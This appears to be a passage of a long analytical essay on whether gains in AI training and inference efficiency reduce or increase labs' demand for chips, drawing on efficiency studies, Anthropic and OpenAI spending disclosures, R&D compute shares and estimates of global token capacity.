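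Scher and the critic ended up closer than their dispute suggests. Scher's overall estimate was about twentyfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up and forecast a thirteenfold fall over the following year for one level of performance. The median is much safer than Scher's other result, because a few unusual models can't move it far.

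*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also supports the distinction. In its sample of models without step-by-step reasoning, training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while the methods shared by all developers became only 7.5 times as efficient. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and technical progress mattered most below the frontier. This suggests that leaders got ahead mainly by using more chips, while better methods helped others follow with fewer chips.

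### Retraining models with one thing changed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which methods produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency over eleven years. They varied parts of a small modern language model and its training: the activation functions (which shape each artificial neuron's output), the way the model keeps track of word order, the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in range, the schedule for the size of its learning steps, and the optimiser that adjusts its weights. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute.

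Together, the tested improvements also made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it was with a pre-2017 design, whereas multiplying their individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even after adding generous published estimates for innovations they did not test, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain for small models, which left a gap of almost 300-fold.

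Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which processes all the words of a passage in parallel, then replaced it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. When they extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, the Transformer's advantage was 352-fold.

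A second gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Influential advice from 2020 had led them to put extra compute mostly into larger models, until researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow just as fast. The error did little harm in small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Improvements that work equally well at any size contribute another 2.6-fold, which brings their estimate of the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that total, measured in logarithms. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only twentyfold, less than chips would have improved in ten years under Moore's law.

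### Why gains at scale favour those with chips

Suppose that under an old method the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to *F*^(−α) as training compute *F* grows, and under a new method in proportion to *F*^(−β). To match a model that somebody has trained with *F* under the new method, a developer using the old one needs compute proportional to

*F*^(β/α)

If β equals α, the new method saves every developer the same fraction of compute. If β is a quarter larger, the saving grows as *F*^0.25, so it is ten times as large for a lab training on 10²⁶ FLOP as for a developer training on 10²². The performance effect is then strong and the access effect weak, at least for developers who train from scratch. Small developers may still catch up by distillation, and so benefit greatly from better methods even though the largest gains go to big labs.

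Such a method also makes additional chips more valuable. In the example, doubling physical compute raises effective compute 2.4-fold. If the value of AI work to a lab grows only logarithmically, an ordinary efficiency gain leaves its demand for chips unchanged, as the economic theory showed, but with this kind of gain the lab would want 25 per cent more chips at the same price. Demand for chips can therefore depend as much on how efficiency improves as on the yearly rate of improvement.

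Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied this to the older estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, and a statistical study would have recorded steady algorithmic progress in years when nobody improved an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same later technique. The models' efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

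Epoch AI objects that the main result requires extending a curve across five orders of magnitude of compute, because the LSTMs in these experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in the curve's slope would change the 352-fold figure considerably. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues allowed the benefits of scale to change over time in their statistical model, they found little sign that they did. I don't put much weight on that finding, since dates and training compute rose together in their data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

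The more serious limitation is that the finding covers only two changes, the later from 2022. Gundlach and colleagues found no such pattern in the smaller improvements made to Transformers since 2017. If future gains resemble those, they will help small developers about as much as large ones. The labs with the most compute would benefit more only from another change on the order of the Transformer. They would also be the first to notice it, because such a method may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

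### What else counts as efficiency

Better training data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired each year's public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets and trained the combinations from scratch, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Small models may benefit unusually from clean data because they have little capacity for useless information, so the balance could differ at the frontier. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web crawl, and developers can gain only a limited amount from filtering a fixed stock of text.

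*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) held the data fixed and found a similar rate. It used records from a contest in which programmers race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to a set accuracy on eight H100s. The operations needed have fallen about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or perhaps 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data. Some of the tricks probably work only in the contest. Gundlach also doubts that data quality accounts for all of the gain attributed to it, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on many repetitions of a small dataset and would have done better with a larger one of the same quality.

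Byrnes's breakdown of a real case shows how many things a falling cost can contain. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 by early 2026, a 600-fold fall. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. Without the hardware, that leaves a hundredfold gain in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. (The prices of running models, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) found falling five- to tenfold a year, likewise reflect cheaper chips and competition.)

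Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. If a lab buys more chips, its utilisation may drop from 60 to 40 per cent because a larger number of chips is harder to connect. Its engineers may then bring utilisation back to 60 per cent and report a 1.5-fold improvement. But anyone who counted the new chips at 60 per cent utilisation has already included that improvement in the growth of compute.

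Distillation causes a similar problem when a study counts the small model's compute but not its teacher's. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, though developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Scher included them, which is reasonable for measuring catch-up because followers can use existing models as teachers, but his rate doesn't apply to a lab that has to train the teacher first.

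Reinforcement learning has made the older estimates harder to use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that capability began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when labs turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning initially improved results on some benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have, but developers publish too little about this stage of training for anyone to estimate a trend. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), adds that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks on their own. Some of its apparent efficiency therefore comes from compute already used in pretraining.

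Nearly all the statistical studies also depend on outsiders' guesses about training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Overestimating the compute of the first model to reach a capability exaggerates catch-up, while overestimating that of the newest frontier models makes recent methods look worse than they are. Training for particular benchmarks nearly always inflates estimates of efficiency gains, because scores rise faster than general ability.

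In early 2026 Ho's best guess was that training efficiency, with reinforcement learning included, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He pointed out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released about six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. There seems to be good evidence that the compute needed to match an existing model falls several-fold a year. The rate at the frontier is much less certain, and the experiments, which leave out reinforcement learning and large scales, give no more than about twofold.

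### From compute per model to total compute

Even an exact rate would not be enough to predict total demand for compute. Each of these studies estimates how much training compute a fixed level of capability requires, but total demand also depends on what capability labs aim for, how many experiments they run and how many customers they serve.

Using less compute to train a model can also mean using more to run it. Scher checked his trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it produced much longer answers at a similar price per word, so running it on the same tests cost more. With enough users, it could need more compute in total than the earlier model.

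Developers also make the opposite trade, training a small model for much longer than is efficient because it takes less compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A lab that does this looks less efficient in studies of training, though it may use less compute overall.

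Some of the most important improvements hardly count as efficiency gains. Patel and Han think new model designs since 2019 have helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Big training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or slow down sharply as chips wait for one another, and much research has gone into preventing this. Such work may not reduce the number of operations in a run of a given size, but it lets a lab use many more chips.

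## Company disclosures: where the saved compute goes

If a lab didn't use the compute saved by better methods for anything else, its spending on chips would level off or fall as its models became cheaper to train. Anthropic is the best lab to test this on, because by late 2026 it had disclosed some information about the size of its training runs and a good deal about its spending.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities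 to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

Kaplan gave a ceiling but no figures for individual models, and "most" may leave out the largest. The LessWrong user backslashN relayed a clarification from Anthropic that the ceiling covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI compute on the forum, replied that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it. The disclosure led him to cut his guess for the Opus 4 models from about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about a quarter of that.

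Training compute may also have grown a good deal while staying below the ceiling. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Mollick's update reporting this. At $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent utilisation, $40 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute in a run could have risen almost fivefold in the next eighteen months without reaching 10²⁶. Over the same period, training efficiency would have risen about fivefold if it tripled each year, and more than thirtyfold if it grew tenfold each year. If compute did grow that much, algorithms would have contributed no more than compute at the lower rate and about twice as much, measured in logarithms, at the higher rate. Kaplan's claim is plausible,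 but it depends on numbers that Anthropic has not published.

### A growing bill for smaller runs

Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold, by You's estimates. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is 92 times the 2023 rate. It spent more in that quarter than in the first half of the year. The first-half figure comes from the company's application to list its shares, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*.

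Part of that last jump came from higher prices rather than more compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from the amended filing that $5 billion of the compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than Anthropic's long contracts. The filing does not give the premium. If Anthropic paid twice the long-contract price, the same chips would have cost $2.5 billion under long contracts, and the quarter's bill would have been about $7.5 billion. That is still far more than in either of the two previous quarters, so the premium would explain only part of the increase.

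The small runs and the large bill are compatible because they measure different things. Let a lab release *n* models a year, and let *F* be the average cost of a final training run. If final runs take a fraction *f* of R&D compute, and the lab spends *S* on inference for customers, then

total spending on compute = *n* × *F* ÷ *f* + *S*

With *F* unchanged, R&D spending still quadruples if the lab releases twice as many models and each takes twice as much experimentation, so that *f* falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If inference spending also quadruples, so does total spending.

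Final training runs are a small part of Anthropic's spending on almost any assumptions. One quarter's spending would pay for about fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or at least eight at the low utilisation of reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A lab also has a reason to keep its models small even when it could afford to train larger ones. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about

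*F* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) active for each word-sized piece of text, or token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Producing a token for a customer takes about 2 × *N*. A lab pays for the first sum once and the second every time someone uses the model, so customers' willingness to pay limits *N*. Nesov worked backwards in this way from the prices of the Opus 4 models. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. His earlier guess of 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens gave 3 × 10²⁶.

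These are an outsider's estimates, but the reasoning suggests that savings in training may not go into a bigger final run. If the cost of serving customers determines a model's size, a better training method may give the lab a better model of the same size. More people then use it, and the extra demand for chips comes from inference.

Some of the saved compute seems to go to the later stages of training. 机器之心 reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, which means that pretraining had not made the later models better at predicting text. Yet their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. The later stages of training must account for most of that rise. Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments,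 which are sets of tasks on which a model practises. Models use compute to attempt the tasks, and researchers use compute to test whether the practice helps, so this work adds to compute use both inside and outside the final training run.

### How labs divide their R&D compute

The best evidence for the fraction *f* comes from Denain and Wu, who compared OpenAI's estimated 2024 spending with figures in the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column of the table is calculated from their results. It assumes that better methods cut the cost of final runs by two thirds, that experiments cost the same as before, and that the lab does not spend the savings.

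| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Fall in R&D compute spending if final runs cost a third as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 15% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8% |

Even if OpenAI had kept all the savings from a threefold gain, it would have cut its R&D bill by only 6 per cent, a reduction that one year's ordinary growth would have hidden. To reduce total demand noticeably, efficiency gains would have to make labs spend less on experiments or inference. Better methods make many experiments cheaper, since researchers can reach a given capability level with a smaller test run, but they also let labs afford to test more ideas.

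The two Chinese companies disclosed what they spent on R&D compute but not what each model cost, so Denain and Wu took each published model's FLOP count from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars. They matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it. To see how much their assumptions affected the results, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, prices and uncertain FLOP counts.

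Some of the results are fragile. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video generator, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share is 12.2 per cent, close to Z.ai's, but this is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, and the lower range raises the estimated cost of final runs. Finally, they measured spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

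Correcting for these problems probably wouldn't make final runs the larger part of R&D. A more important limitation is that each company has only one figure. If labs use the compute they save for experiments, the share that goes to final runs should fall as efficiency rises, but nobody outside the companies has figures over time that would show whether it does.

The comparison between the companies is also largely inconclusive. A follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Where followers do save on experiments, other companies have paid for part of the R&D behind their models.

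Only partial figures are available for Anthropic. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The $4.1 billion presumably covers much besides final training runs, and the expenses come from a projection Anthropic made in December 2025.

In September 2026 Anthropic released its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to show the public where developers concentrate their efforts. It chose compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's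 R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent. These shares cover only R&D compute, so they don't show how much went to customers, and they don't separate final runs from experiments. One large training run could also change every percentage in a period as short as a week.

Still, the 12 per cent is notable because models could do little useful research on their own a few years earlier. Jevons expected cheaper steam power to create new uses for coal, and research agents are a similar new use for compute. Figures for several years would show whether this use added to the old ones or replaced them.

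Karthik Tadepalli has described a reason for a lab to buy more chips as its research becomes more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model in which progress in software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is R&D compute. One more unit of compute then adds progress in proportion to (*L*/*C*)^0.55. If AI tools triple the labour, an extra chip becomes 1.8 times as useful as before. If chips and progress keep the same value, the lab gains by adding compute until that has tripled too.

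Tadepalli applied the model to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would have scaled up its R&D compute in response, and that counting this brings AI's own share below half. The conclusion depends on how much researchers need chips to test their ideas, which economists and AI researchers dispute. If Tadepalli is right, more productive research makes a lab want more chips even while training each model takes fewer.

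### Why GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5

OpenAI is the clearest example of a lab that used less compute for its final training run but kept spending. It did not publish the training compute for GPT-5 (August 2025) or GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, so comparing them depends on Epoch AI's estimates.

Epoch AI's main explanation was that reinforcement learning had become a better use of compute than pretraining. In 2024 OpenAI had found a way to teach models to reason step by step. The reinforcement learning stage still used little compute, so adding more brought large gains. OpenAI could get a better product by giving a smaller model a lot of this training than by pretraining a larger one. In principle it could have done both, but a longer reinforcement learning stage needs suitable tasks and many trial runs, which take time and chips, and competitors were releasing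 models every few months.

Later disclosures support the first part of that explanation. Here are OpenAI's pretraining losses, with the scores that Anthropic gave the finished models on its capabilities index, as 机器之心 reported them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text, and OpenAI's investment in its pretraining raised the score by 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning models gained 15 and 22 points with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. Anthropic had an interest in this contrast because Kaplan was arguing against limits on AI based on pretraining loss alone, but the loss figures come from OpenAI.

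GPT-5 reached a higher capability than GPT-4.5 with less compute in its final training run, but OpenAI's total R&D spending did not fall. Epoch AI expected the smaller run to be temporary, because once OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning to the scale of pretraining, further gains would again require more of both. OpenAI's next generation of models would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

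OpenAI did return to better pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. The figures don't show whether OpenAI used more compute or better methods. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so better programming data might account for some of the fall. Its models' scores on the capabilities index did not accelerate nearly as much.

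GPT-5 therefore shows that a lab will move compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments as their returns change. If a lab uses less compute for any one of these, or for the final training run as a whole, that is poor evidence that it wants fewer chips.

### Earlier reports of a rebound

Meta reported something similar before the chatbot boom. Wu and colleagues at the company wrote in *Sustainable AI* (2022) that better software and hardware had cut the operating energy footprint of its AI systems by 28.5 per cent over two years. Meta's electricity use for AI still rose, which they called an example of the Jevons paradox because greater efficiency had encouraged new uses.

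Unlike most outsiders, Meta's engineers could see total compute use as well as the savings. Their evidence also covers everyday use as well as training, since it includes systems that recommend posts and rank advertisements for billions of people. But Meta's business was growing, and its managers had other reasons to put AI into more products. To show that the savings caused the growth in compute use, Wu and colleagues would have needed to know which new uses Meta would have turned down without the savings.

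Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, looked for the same effect across the industry. They started from 897 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database and, where there was enough information, estimated the energy and metals used in training and the carbon emitted. For 131 models, they calculated chip-hours by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run. For another 103, they divided the training FLOP by the chips' peak speed, assuming 27 per cent utilisation, roughly what the first group had achieved. They estimated that training GPT-4 took 57 million chip-hours and about 33 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

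Energy use per model and the number of chips per training run both rose exponentially between 2012 and 2025, even though chips became far more efficient and developers improved their algorithms. Making the chips accounted for about a fifth of the carbon footprint of training GPT-4 and nearly all of its metal use, so replacing old chips with more efficient ones causes environmental harm that isn't reflected in electricity use. Morand and colleagues found that optimisation coincided with larger models, which they considered consistent with a "producer rebound", in which developers use efficiency gains to build bigger models.

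The evidence supports nothing stronger than this careful wording. The study shows that the footprint of training kept growing despite savings per operation. That could also have happened if efficiency had slowed the growth considerably, because demand for better models could have exceeded the savings. The sample is only 26 per cent of the database and is weighted towards developers who publish details of their training. It covers only training runs, and for 30 models built on an existing one, it includes at most the last stage of training. It therefore misses the compute that seems to have grown most at the frontier labs.

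The exponential trend is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure, because training runs can get much larger over a decade while becoming a smaller share of a lab's spending. A run of just under 10²⁶ FLOP would still be several times the size of GPT-4's, which researchers usually put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What the labs would have spent anyway

Spending and efficiency rose together at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The theory of demand makes it possible to say how little follows from that. If chip prices stay the same, a lab's demand for compute grows each year by a factor of

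*k* × *A*^(*e* − 1)

where *A* is the yearly gain in efficiency, *e* is the price elasticity of demand for AI work, and *k* now stands for growth from every other cause. It is also the growth that would have occurred without the efficiency gain. Take fourfold growth, as in Anthropic's spending. The table gives the values of *k* that would produce it:

| Elasticity *e* | *k* if efficiency triples | *k* if efficiency rises tenfold |
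|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

In the top row, efficiency held spending down, and without it Anthropic would have wanted to spend seven or even thirteen times as much as the year before. In the bottom row, efficiency caused much of the growth. All six cells fit the observed spending equally well. Faster efficiency gains make it harder to tell which one is right, because they widen the range of scenarios that fit the same spending.

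Even the largest value of *k* is plausible. According to Rijo, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is three times as fast as the trend in its compute spending. Training alone cost about nine tenths of revenue in 2025, while all compute and infrastructure cost 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 and a little under 60 per cent in the third quarter. A company whose sales are growing that fast will buy more chips whether or not its researchers find better algorithms.

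Subtracting the effect of revenue and crediting efficiency with the remainder would understate the rebound, since part of that revenue came from better models that efficiency made possible. If a new training method makes Claude good enough to attract a million more programmers, and Anthropic rents chips to serve them, those chips belong to the rebound, but holding revenue constant would exclude them. Leaving revenue out altogether would overstate the rebound by crediting efficiency with customers who would have come anyway.

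Competition is another possible cause, since a lab may increase its spending mainly because its rivals do. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if the leading labs agree to slow down together, which suggests that the figures partly reflect a race. Efficiency and competition are also hard to separate, because when a discovery spreads to every lab, followers can catch up, and the leader may buy chips to restore its advantage.

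Capital has been abundant too. According to Epoch AI, growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. Its managers know its efficiency gains better than anyone, and they evidently don't expect to need fewer chips. But the total by itself doesn't imply that compute will go on quadrupling. The contracts run for up to twenty years, and spread evenly over that period they come to about $45 billion a year, not much above current spending, though the payments may come early and Anthropic will no doubt sign more.

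There are few clean historical tests of how efficiency gains affect demand for chips. In 2022, DeepMind showed that developers had been using too little training text for the size of their models. This gave every lab an efficiency gain at once, for reasons unrelated to demand. But no one can isolate its effect by comparing chip orders before and after, because ChatGPT, released the same year, also brought in a hundred million new users.

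Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose that each company log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose, and publish audited totals. These records would supply some of this evidence, though they are meant to verify a slowdown in AI research. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat if companies had a strong motive, but that further checks could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

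The same logs would show what happens when a lab adopts a better training method. If the lab moves the freed chips to experiments within weeks, it has reused the saved compute, and if the chips sit idle or the lab lets a rental contract lapse, it has reduced its compute use. Researchers could check this for dozens of improvements a year. Many would be too small for customers to notice, so researchers could mostly separate their effect on compute use from the effect of revenue.

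Logs would not show how many chips the lab would have bought in the long run without an efficiency gain. To estimate that, one would want to compare the purchasing plans managers drew up before they knew of the gain with what they ordered afterwards. Records of rejected compute requests would also help, because they come close to revealing compute's shadow price, which is the value to the lab of one more unit. If researchers' rejected proposals become more valuable after the gain, the gain has made compute scarcer inside the lab.

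At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay may be a useful accidental test, because it presumably freed many chips for reasons unrelated to chip prices or the number of customers. How Anthropic used those chips during the delay would give some indication of which uses of compute were waiting for capacity, but six weeks is too short to show much about how many chips the company would buy over several years.

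Outsiders are unlikely to learn where the saved compute goes. When METR's evaluators examined Anthropic's research from the inside in October, the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Details of how a lab uses its compute would help show where the savings go, but they are also valuable to its competitors.

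## Market evidence: prices, rationing and the demand for tokens

Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, so a surge in customer use raises the cost of every experiment. Suppose a research team wants 10,000 H100s for a week, or 1.68 million chip-hours, and the lab rents them under an old contract at $1.70 an hour, for a total of $2.9 million. If waiting customers would pay $5 for what each chip-hour produces, the lab gives up $8.4 million in sales by running the experiment.

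A lab can't use all its chips to serve customers, because without training new models it would soon lose customers to rivals. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. How much compute remains for training depends on how fast customer demand grows compared with the supply of chips.

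### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the supply of tokens per second. The calculation, from May 2026, assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips run only Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. The calculation also assumes that the chips sit in racks of 72, each user receives at least 35 tokens a second, and every answer is 1,000 tokens long. It uses prompts of 8,000 tokens for general use and 25,000 or 128,000 for agents, which often read long documents or large amounts of code.

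Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results in a cache, which takes a lot of calculation. In decoding, they write the answer one token at a time. For each token they have to fetch the model's parameters and every user's cache from memory, so moving data takes longer than calculating. For *B* users sharing a GB200 rack, with 8,000-token prompts, a full round takes about

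*t* = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*) milliseconds

The first term is the time for the calculations in both stages. The second is the time for moving data, which is 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each user's cache. Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds is spent fetching the parameters for each of the thousand output tokens. Only the longer of the two times counts, because servers can process one batch's prompts while they write another batch's answers.

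Memory is the limit up to about 870 users, and with few users, each additional one adds almost no processing time. Beyond 870, calculation is the limit, and the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second however many users share it. With 25,000-token prompts, calculation becomes the limit at 130 users. Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This helps only while memory is the limit.

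Real chips fall short of their rated speeds, so Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated calculation speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, with a 5-millisecond delay at each step. This cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The correction is uncertain because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

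Here are the results for all the chips together. The last column, calculated from the others, adds the tokens in the prompts.

| Tokens in prompt and answer | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Longer prompts cut the chips' output fortyfold, mostly because the chips have more input to process. The total number of tokens processed, input plus output, falls less than threefold. The distinction matters because public figures for demand usually combine input and output. Exponential View, a technology research firm, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI compared this estimate with its figures for output and concluded that the chips could meet the demand, at least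 with short and medium prompts. If most of the 5 billion are input tokens, the chips could process 13 to 36 times that many.

The model therefore doesn't show that the world had too few chips for the tokens people were using in early 2026. But it leaves out training, and the leading AI models probably need much more compute per token than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5. If half of that price was profit, as Epoch AI guesses, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much to serve.

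Potential demand is also much larger than current use. About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If they all used as many tokens as the average Meta employee, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each instead spent $300 a day, the limit Apple reportedly sets for some of its engineers, they would need 4 billion, eight times what the chips could supply with the longest prompts. The higher figure assumes every engineer spends up to one company's limit, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

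### The gap between supply and demand

Growth rates are the stronger part of Epoch AI's argument. The world's inference capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Google's token count and Exponential View's estimate have both been growing about tenfold. To keep up, providers would have to get

10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9

times as many tokens from each unit of capacity every year. If capacity grew only 2.6-fold, as Epoch AI measured for 8-bit speed, the necessary gain would be 3.8-fold. At the 4.6-fold growth it measured for agentic inference, the gain would be 2.2-fold.

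A gain of that size would look achievable if customers kept buying the same quality, since Zhang and colleagues found that the price of inference of a given quality falls by about 70 per cent a year, or 3.3-fold. But Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid for a million input tokens stayed close to $1 throughout 2025, because customers moved to better models as older ones became cheaper. Better models may need as much compute per token as their predecessors did, in which case the efficiency gain has improved quality without increasing the number of tokens the chips produce.

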